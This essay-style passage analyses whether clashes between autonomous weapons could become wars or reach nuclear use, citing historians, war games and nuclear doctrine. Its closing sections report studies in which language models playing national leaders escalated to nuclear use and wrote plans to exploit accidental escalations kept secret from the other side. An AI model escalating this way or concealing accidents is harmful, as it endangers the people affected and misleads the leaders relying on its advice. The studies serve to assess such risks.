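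The inspectors' job is much easier in peacetime, when shots between rival states are so rare that inspectors could examine every one and both governments would know that an explanation was due. An inquiry would take weeks, so it could not halt the exchange under investigation, but the prospect of one might discourage a commander from removing human approval.

The glass box records nothing until a weapon fires. A fleet could patrol for years with its boats set to attack on their own, and its records would look the same as those of a fleet whose officers had kept control. A treaty that banned the use of autonomous weapons could rely on such records after an incident, but one that banned their possession would need another way to find out what the boats were set to do.

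## Whether an accidental clash would grow into a war

If nothing halts an exchange of fire between two fleets of uncrewed boats, it ends when one side runs out of boats or ammunition. According to the fourth premise, the two governments will then find themselves at war or will keep fighting. Several historians reject this, arguing that governments choose their wars and that a mishap may give a government an excuse to fight but does not force it to.

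### The case that governments choose their wars

In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. Other scholars had called some of these wars accidental, but he struggled to find one that was. Leaders chose to fight, though they often failed to foresee how long and bloody the war would be. Blainey thought optimism was the main reason they made that choice. Two countries can be bitter rivals for generations without going to war, and the danger comes when one of them expects to gain something by fighting that it cannot get in peace.

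In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, apply Blainey's findings to China and Taiwan. They argue that if war followed a collision at sea, the collision would be only a pretext, and war would come because Beijing had decided the time was right for a war it had long prepared for. They add that the fear of accidents is itself a weakness, because China may accept the risk of dangerously close encounters in the expectation that a nervous Washington will send fewer ships and aircraft.

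The British military historian Michael Howard similarly wrote in *The Causes of Wars* that he had yet to find a war that began by accident. He called starting a war "almost by definition a deliberate and carefully considered act". He argued that states fight less from anger than from too much reasoning, because their leaders work out how some distant event might weaken them years later and decide to fight while they still can.

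Howard's conclusion depends largely on his definition of an accidental war as "a war begun by mistake and continued with no political purpose". Hardly any war could meet that definition, because once a war begins, both sides soon have a purpose, if only to avoid losing. The strict sense of accidental war is less demanding, because a leader's decision can be deliberate, as Howard says, and still rest on an error without which the war would not have happened.

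If Pottinger and Turpin treat any war that follows a mishap as evidence of an earlier decision to fight, no war could count against their view. They would need plans or orders from before the mishap showing that the government already meant to attack.

Blainey's survey is still strong evidence. It covers about three centuries in which sentries, captains and frontier garrisons must have made many mistakes, and he could not find a clear case of a mistake that caused a war. He also looked for wars that officers had started without permission from their governments, and found few. In September 1931 Japanese army officers captured the Chinese city of Mukden, and then the rest of Manchuria, without authorisation from Tokyo. The officers had chosen this war beforehand, although their government had not, and they kept advancing because they wanted the territory. If a software fault made an autonomous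 boat fire, there would be no such motive behind the attack, and a war would follow only if someone then decided to keep fighting.

### How few wars were pre-emptive

An accidental clash is most likely to lead to war if leaders believe a large attack is imminent and decide to strike first. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined how often states had gone to war for that reason. He counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, he found only three such wars in the twentieth century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

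*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) covers 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997. If Reiter's three are the only pre-emptive wars among them, they make up just under 4 percent.

The count covers only wars, so it doesn't show how often leaders who feared an attack struck first. If they had that fear in 60 crises, they struck in 5 percent of them, but if they had it in only six, they struck in half. None of the three wars began with a malfunction, so Reiter's work is evidence about how leaders respond to fear, not how they respond to errors.

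The Carnegie Council essay suggests that pre-emption is so rare because a government that sees its rival mobilising can seldom tell whether the rival means to attack or to defend itself, and so has a reason to wait. Autonomous weapons could remove some of that doubt. A leader who learns that the other side's boats have just sunk 40 vessels no longer has to interpret preparations. The other side clearly seems to be attacking, although a sensor error may have started the attack.

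### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of leaders who lost control of events. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia. Germany supported Austria-Hungary, Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally.

Germany's war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, depended on mobilising faster than Russia. Most of the German army was to defeat France first and then turn east before the Russian army was ready. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided to prepare secretly for mobilisation, and German intelligence detected the preparations. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

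At three in the morning on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, and Britain was offering to help arrange one. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation, and Germany declared war on 1 August. Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* that the leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

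In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's mobilisation cut the diplomacy short. But he points out that the governments had become interested in a settlement only because military preparations had made the threat of war real. Russian leaders also understood, at least in outline, the risk they were taking. They tried to hide their preparations because they knew these might provoke Germany.

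Two scholars who reply to Trachtenberg give accident an even smaller role. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia, because Russia was growing stronger and Germany might not get another good chance. If so, the order in which the armies mobilised made little difference. Stephen Schuker comes close to this view. Historians have disputed the German documents for a century, and Jervis doubts in the introduction that they will ever settle the matter.

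Political leaders could also override military logic. Raymond Poincaré, the French president, insisted on keeping troops ten kilometres behind the border, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. He feared that an unplanned incident would make France look like the aggressor to its own people and to Britain.

None of these readings makes the war accidental in the strict sense, because no malfunction or false alarm caused it. If the war plans did narrow the leaders' choices, the war was inadvertent. The mechanism still matters for autonomous weapons, because a swarm close to a rival's may lose most of its value within seconds if the rival fires first, much as Germany's plan lost value with every day of waiting. But German generals thought they could lose the war by waiting, whereas a government that loses a hundred drones still has its army,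 its cities and time to think.

### Three errors that did not lead to war

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, Iran did not accept that the shooting was a mistake. The Forge reports that Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But Iran did not attack the United States in response, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

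Iran's leaders had time to decide how to respond, because the airliner was already lost and no second attack followed. They were also in a weak position, because eight years of war had exhausted the country and the US Navy had destroyed or damaged several Iranian ships in a single day that April. The shootdown may have helped persuade them to end the war with Iraq by convincing them that America would otherwise join it.

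On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its targeters had confused the embassy with a Yugoslav military building. Chinese leaders rejected that explanation, allowed large protests outside the American embassy in Beijing and suspended military talks. President Clinton apologised, but China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take his phone call for a week.

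Pottinger and Turpin write that the bombing created no serious risk of war. China had no forces near Belgrade that could have returned fire, its military was much weaker than America's, and its leaders wanted to join the World Trade Organization. As in the Iranian case, the government that suffered the loss held back even though it thought the act might have been deliberate.

The third error was a real malfunction or close to one. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew for a few minutes and crashed in Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, and nobody died. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical fault during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

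Pakistan's leaders had no time to stop the missile, but they were able to wait two days for an explanation. They had good reasons to wait. Only one missile had come, it had done little damage, and a ceasefire along the disputed line in Kashmir had held for about a year. India and Pakistan also both have nuclear weapons, so both had much to lose from a war. Waiting would have been harder if the missile had hit a barracks during a border crisis.

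### When another attack seems likely

People who fear flash wars can reply that in all three cases, people were involved and had time to decide what to do. No Pakistani battery was programmed to destroy the launcher of any incoming missile. If one had been, India might have lost a launcher and its crew within minutes of its mistaken launch, and Indian leaders would have had to decide how to respond to a Pakistani attack.

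The reply is right that these incidents provide no evidence about whether two sets of machines would stop shooting. But they do provide evidence about what leaders do afterwards, and leaders need not act at machine speed. If two fleets fire at each other for 16 seconds and one runs out of ammunition, both governments then have at least minutes, and possibly days, to decide what to do next.

How they use that time probably depends on what they expect to happen next. Iran, China and Pakistan each suffered one blow and saw no sign of another. But after a clash between fleets, both sides may still have boats within range of each other, ready to fire again. The leaders must then worry about a second exchange while still trying to understand the first.

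The Cuban missile crisis supports this. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and President Kennedy decided not to retaliate. But *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites the minutes of a meeting that day at which Kennedy said that if more planes came under fire, the United States should bomb the missile sites.

The peaceful outcomes of the three errors are weak evidence on their own, because all three would still have ended peacefully about 30 percent of the time if each had carried a one-in-three chance of war. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) adds recent crises. An Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and Iran attacked Israel with a large number of drones and missiles that April, but neither event started a full-scale war. Both attacks were deliberate, so the restraint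 that followed is more striking than restraint after a mistake. Israel and Iran did fight a larger war in June 2025, which Israel began on purpose.

If historians could list 30 comparable incidents, none of which led to war, they could be 95 percent confident that the risk per incident was below about 10 percent, assuming the incidents were independent and alike. But even if the risk were only 1 percent, the chance of at least one war over 50 incidents would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Whether autonomous weapons make clashes more frequent could therefore matter as much as whether they make each one more dangerous.

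### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Clashes between uncrewed vehicles might be safer than the cases above because nobody dies in them. Two incidents in 2015 came close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, though it did not attack Turkey itself. The incidents differed in other ways, and the second may have angered Russia more because it was the second.

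On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says that no wider war followed because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump seemed to agree, saying that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

The United States came closer to striking Iran than this account suggests. According to The Forge, Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries instead. People had most of a day to reconsider the strike, and Trump cancelled it near the end of that time.

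In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The drone was lost, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. The Forge treats both incidents as examples of moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when someone else bears the consequences or when the consequences seem minor. It argues that Russian and Iranian commanders were bolder because no American life was at stake. This is a plausible inference from their actions, but neither government has published its commanders' reasoning.

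About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, during a larger attack on Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied meaning to hit targets in Poland, but Polish leaders believed the incursion was deliberate. Poland called for formal consultations with its allies, who sent more aircraft to the region. No one died, and pilots fired only with human approval, so the alliance could treat the drones as an air defence problem rather than the start of a war with Russia.

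An earlier exchange in Syria shows how the restraint can fail. On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, and Israeli forces destroyed it. Israel's leaders decided that shooting down the drone would not deter the next one, so they bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The Forge credits Russian intervention with ending the exchange.

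The first loss in Syria was an uncrewed vehicle, but the response put pilots in danger, and the loss of a crewed jet led to the largest strikes. Using uncrewed vehicles therefore helps prevent escalation only while the fighting stays among them. A single hit by a patrol of uncrewed boats on a crewed frigate could remove that safeguard. Even so, the Syrian exchange ended within a day, and none of the governments involved went to full-scale war over it.

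### War games with drones and thinking machines

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used seven war games to compare losing a drone with losing a crew. The 28 players had military experience, and about half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, and each team played the staff of an American air operations centre.

In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Everything else was the same. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

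| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Those who had lost a crew spoke of duty to the dead and of making sure such attacks had serious consequences. They still tried to limit the danger, and one team chose to bomb hangars because few people were likely to be inside.

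Only seven games were played, but all three teams in the crewed group recommended strikes and none of the four in the drone group did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever the type of aircraft, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

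Restraint may lead a rival to shoot down more drones, because it expects no retaliation. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another war game, and Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his view that drones make confrontations more frequent but usually less intense. Suppose the chance of war is 1 percent each time a state loses a crewed aircraft and 0.1 percent each time it loses a drone. A state that loses one crewed aircraft a year would lower its risk of war by switching to drones if it then lost five a year, but not if it lost ten.

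RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reached a more worrying result with a different kind of game. The forces in its conflict included AI and autonomous systems, and players signaled resolve and commitment through the autonomy settings they chose for those systems. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

A commander who switches weapons to a more autonomous mode to look determined also makes the weapons harder to stop, so a signal meant to deter the enemy could help cause the clash. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. It drew these lessons from one exploratory game, which can show how such escalation could happen, but not how often it would, or whether the same players would have done better with slower weapons.

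The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different stages of a clash. Lin-Greenberg's teams learned of a loss after it had happened and had half an hour to respond. In RAND's game, the speed of the machines affected how the conflict unfolded. Machines could escalate a clash, as RAND describes, and leaders could then decline to go to war over the lost equipment, as Lin-Greenberg would predict.

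Neither study tested that combination. Katunia shot down one aircraft on purpose, and no opposing team replied to the players' plans. Real leaders might have lost 50 boats in 20 seconds, with 50 more still in range of the enemy, and would have to judge whether the other government was telling the truth about a software fault. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could wear out a state's restraint, particularly if it has few drones to spare. His players were also mostly officers, who might weigh public opinion less than a president would. A useful follow-up would vary the number of machines lost, whether anyone died, and how soon the rival admitted the error. (Researchers have also run war games with language models in place of people, mostly on nuclear crises.)

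### Enlarging a war that has begun

The historians' objection is much weaker once a war is under way. Blainey claims that leaders intend to fight, but not that they intend the war they get, and Howard thought leaders probably got a result they did not expect in at least half of all cases. If autonomous weapons drove a limited war far beyond its original aims, that would be consistent with both historians' findings.

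Reiter's list supports the same conclusion, since two of his three pre-emptive wars enlarged a conflict that had already begun. China intervened in Korea four months into the war there, and in 1914 Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia two days before Russia's general mobilisation. The exception was the war of 1967. Three cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that leaders are more willing to strike first when their neighbours are already fighting.

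CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports a similar pattern in a series of crisis simulations. In every scenario, once the conflict crossed a key threshold and risked becoming a regional war, most participants felt drawn to escalate, although they did not expect to gain much of an advantage. This fits poorly with Blainey's view that optimism drives decisions to fight, at least for decisions made during a war.

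Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, wrote in a passage that opens *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that a main consequence of limited war, and possibly a main purpose, is "to raise the risk of larger war". A government that fights for a few islands is partly betting that its opponent will fear this risk more and give way first. Automated return fire would increase the risk without anyone deciding to, and neither government would know by how much.

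Deaths also affect how leaders respond. If the northern state has already lost several hundred sailors when the southern network attacks its harbour, as in the earlier example, its leaders may not care much whether an officer or a program chose the targets. An apology that might have worked in peacetime could look like a trick to gain time.

Governments sometimes keep a war limited after a serious breach. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots during the Korean War, and both governments kept quiet about it to avoid a larger war. Uncrewed vehicles could make such silence easier because, as Lin-Greenberg points out, a government can hide or disown a lost drone more readily than a dead or captured pilot. That would help if the machines had destroyed only other machines far out at sea, but not if they had attacked a harbour in view of a city.

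Mistaking a malfunction for an attack also does more harm in peacetime, because a government that responds may start a war it could have avoided. That gives it a strong reason to investigate first. Once a war is under way, much of that harm is already happening, and a government's forces may suffer further losses while it investigates, so it needs less evidence before it hits back.

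## How a conventional clash could reach nuclear weapons

Suppose both states on the strait have nuclear weapons, and their uncrewed boats have just fought with conventional missiles. The clash could lead to nuclear use if one government feared losing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by keeping some missiles on mobile trucks or in hidden submarines. They also need radars, satellites and command posts to detect an attack and order retaliation. If leaders expect to lose their nuclear forces soon, they have a reason to use them before that happens.

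### Swarms near launchers, radars and submarines

Swarms could threaten nuclear forces with conventional weapons alone. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagines them searching for mobile missile launchers, disabling early-warning systems, wearing down air defences ahead of a larger strike, and hunting submarines. An attacker might do some of this for reasons unrelated to nuclear war. An air force that wants to bomb a port usually tries to destroy the radars around it first, and one of them may also watch for nuclear missiles. Destroying that radar would be inadvertent escalation, because the defending government would lose part of its warning system just when it most wanted to know whether a nuclear attack was coming.

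Finding a launcher is easier than destroying it. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher at once, perhaps across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons, and strike before the launchers moved. A launcher truck that drives at 40 km/h for half an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. An armed drone that stays above the truck removes the delay between finding it and striking it, but the drone has to get past air defences, and the attacker needs at least one drone for every launcher.

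The attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers, since one surviving missile could destroy a city. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding and hitting each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) for a force of 10 and about 1.5 percent for a force of 40. Large forces are therefore much safer than small ones, unless a single failure, such as a hacked command network, could disable all the launchers at once.

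Experts disagree about whether drones could find and follow submarines. Johnson reports doubts that sensors on small drones could reliably detect a deeply submerged submarine, or that the drones' batteries would last long enough to search an ocean. Others reply that drones could wait at the narrow passages that submarines use after leaving port. But drones with enough range to follow a submarine out to sea are too slow to keep up with it. Horowitz thinks even watching the passages would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniaturisation as well as AI.

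Johnson argues that swarms could be destabilising even if they could not find the submarines, because the belief that they can would create distrust. That is plausible, since leaders act on what they believe. But a worried government with years to respond has safer options than striking first, such as building more missiles or spreading them out, though it would not have time for these in a crisis. A June 2025 paper by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests that China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to such worries about American conventional weapons.

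The war in Ukraine has tested part of this argument. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike bases for Russia's strategic bombers and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it still had its submarines and its missiles in silos, so the strikes came nowhere near removing its ability to retaliate. A state with only a dozen launchers might react differently to losing half of them.

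### Systems that serve both kinds of war

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which SIPRI calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire short-range missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States uses some of its nuclear-capable bombers for conventional strikes on ships.

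Autonomous weapons could make entanglement more dangerous. An officer who selects each target can check it against a list of launchers that must not be attacked. A drone with orders to attack any missile launcher it finds will attack an Iskander launcher whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, because the launchers look the same from above. A commander could keep the drone out of areas where nuclear units are based, but mobile launchers leave those areas during a crisis.

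The damage could also spread through a network. In one of SIPRI's examples, a state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Christian Ruhl imagines an exchange between cyber defences in which the victim also concludes that its deterrent is under attack, although no person chose the target.

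Governments could reduce this risk by separating nuclear and conventional systems, at great expense, or by telling each other which radars and satellites to leave alone. But that information would also help an enemy plan a first strike. Horowitz, who doubts many of the arguments about AI and nuclear danger, accepts that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war. This route to nuclear use depends less on future technology than the others do, because the shared systems already exist.

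### Losing before anyone can decide

A government may also fear that it will lose a conventional war before its leaders have time to make a reasoned decision. Horowitz describes how this fear could lead states to change their nuclear plans before a war. One change is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Another is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both make it easier to retaliate after a surprise attack, but they also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

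States differ in how exposed they are to such errors. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI, so they would have more time to discover a mistake before acting on it.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and received no reply from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Such a system could calm leaders in a crisis, because they could wait for proof of an attack, knowing that retaliation would follow if they died. But it would also create a new way for a technical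 error to start a nuclear war.

Horowitz doubts that a fast conventional defeat would change much, because nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly. If one swarm destroys another in nine seconds, the losing state still has its cities and nuclear missiles, and an invasion would take at least days. The fear of nuclear escalation is more realistic if conventional missiles or cyberattacks could kill the state's leaders or cut them off from their forces within minutes.

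AI might also give leaders more time. If software recognises a missile launch five minutes sooner than people would, leaders gain five minutes to check for a false alarm. This works only if the software is reliable, and its developers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. New weapons may also offset this gain. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide on a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten.

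### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. As Horowitz writes, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in the command bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Some accounts, including SIPRI's, mistakenly state that he chose not to report the alarm.

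He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm, and Altmann and Sauer fear that a glint of sunlight could cause a similar error in a swarm. Petrov later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

The case shows that a person can judge an alarm using knowledge that the sensors do not provide, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. Armed forces could lose this judgment by removing such officers. Horowitz adds that they could also lose it while keeping the officer, if a future officer in Petrov's position trusted the software too much to question it.

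One case cannot show how often officers would make the right choice. Even if only one officer in 20 would have doubted the alarm, there was a 5 percent chance of having one on duty that night. The case also does not show that a different report would have led to war, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could have looked at the radar data before advising the Soviet leadership.

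The case is also weaker evidence that people are better than machines at this task. A program that required radar confirmation before declaring an attack would have rejected the alarm too, though its designers would have had to think of that rule in advance. People can also make mistakes when the machine is right, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

### Who might automate nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use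 nuclear weapons, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not use that phrase.

Outsiders cannot easily check these promises, but Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, thinks leaders would keep them. He argues that politicians do not hand the most important decision of their lives to someone else, and that a democratic leader who proposed giving it to a machine would soon lose office. Armed forces also have little military reason to want AI to make nuclear decisions. They want it to find small moving targets quickly, but they choose most nuclear targets long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

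This argument is persuasive for deliberate first strikes by a confident state. It is weaker for retaliation, as one of Singer's readers objected, because a nuclear power has already automated part of that process with Perimeter. The promises also cover only the launch decision, so a state can keep them all while its conventional swarms threaten a rival's launchers.

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A confident state gains little from extra speed and could lose a great deal through an error. A state that expects to lose its weapons in the first hour may accept an unreliable automated system because it fears that it otherwise couldn't retaliate at all.

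He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might be tempted. SIPRI considers India's force vulnerable too, because it is relatively small and not very diverse. India and Pakistan are also neighbours, so their leaders would have less time to check a warning. China has doubted its ability to retaliate, but it is building more missiles, which should reduce those doubts. In the earlier calculation, going from 10 launchers to 40 improved a state's safety more than any plausible reduction in its reaction time.

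Russia does not fit the thesis neatly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, uncrewed underwater vehicle that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior to America's. That may well be true, but adding a second cause makes the thesis harder to test. Poseidon also complicates Singer's argument, because a president who kept the launch decision would still be trusting a machine to carry a nuclear weapon for long periods without a crew.

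Horowitz thinks dictators may like machines because they distrust their own officers, while Singer thinks dictators are the least willing to give up control. Both could be right if a dictator automates the work of subordinates but still gives the final order.

A state's confidence in its nuclear forces also depends on what its rivals deploy. If a strong state buys swarms that can hunt mobile launchers, it may push a weaker state towards launch on warning or automated retaliation, and so face a greater risk of nuclear attack by mistake. The strong state could reduce this risk by keeping its swarms away from the weaker state's nuclear forces, but the weaker state might not believe they would stay away.

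### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how language models, the software behind chatbots, behave when they play leaders in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model run all eight nations in each simulation. The nations chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

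Nuclear attacks averaged no more than 0.21 percent of actions for any of the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, compared with about 7 percent for an unfinished version of GPT-4 without that training. Its justification for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. SIPRI cites this study as evidence that models escalated more than human participants did, but the study had no human players. The models are also several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

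Nuclear use was far more common in a newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack or went further.

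| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself. King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the milder word "signalling" in its headline, but it also quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use.

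A much lower rate per decision could produce this figure. An average game contained about 31 decisions, so if each had an independent 9 percent chance of reaching the tactical level, about 95 percent of games would reach it at least once. The ranking also places threats to attack cities above a limited strike, so a model could reach the tactical level by making such a threat, without firing a nuclear weapon.

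The rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats to attack cities counted fully only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Even so, the rules included eight ways to make concessions or surrender, and no model ever chose one.

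Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The program informed only the model whose action it had replaced. Two of the three full nuclear wars began when the program replaced lesser actions chosen by GPT-5.2. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make an action more severe, and counts 46 accidents in 21 games.

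The objection is fair if the aim is to measure which actions the models would choose. For accidental war, it matters more how the models used the secret that an escalation was accidental. Payne quotes plans the models wrote to exploit an accident, for instance by using the reputation for recklessness it had given them. India admitted its accidental missile launch two days later, and Pakistan did not retaliate. An adviser that recommended silence in such a case would be advising against one of the best ways to stop an accident from becoming a war.

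Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking separate multiple-choice questions in which nothing rewarded force. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers, and the researchers asked each question five times. When deciding how far to escalate, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States.

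The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether officials would have escalated less or answered more consistently.

### Advice to leaders

These experiments provide little evidence about weapons in the field. The software in a drone identifies objects and steers towards them, and it has no list of options from surrender to nuclear war. The experiments also don't show that a model will ever control a launch. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that such models already advise human strategists.

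Advice matters most after the first clash, when leaders have minutes or hours to decide what it meant. An AI assistant might summarise the reports, estimate what the enemy will do next and suggest responses. SIPRI warns that such software may be good at making sense of data but poor at judging intentions. Leaders have to judge intentions when a rival claims that its boats malfunctioned. Rivera and colleagues fear that officials may come to follow a model's advice with little thought.

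Singer considers it very unlikely that a leader would consult AI about a nuclear strike, let alone follow its advice against their own judgment. The reader who objected about retaliation also doubted that a leader would ignore an adviser with more knowledge than any human. The reader is probably right that AI would be consulted, particularly because staff officers can use a model to draft options before a president sees them. Even a president who never uses AI could then receive a list that includes a nuclear threat suggested by the model, which might have left it out if the staff had asked the same question again.

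Singer thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war even if leaders never take a model's advice, because an AI arms race makes governments feel less secure, false or misunderstood information leads them to misjudge each other, and faster weapons leave them less time to think. He also expects opposing military AI systems to interact for the first time in a real confrontation, where he calls miscalculation "almost certain". That goes further than the evidence, but a government with few launchers and only minutes to decide would have little margin for error.
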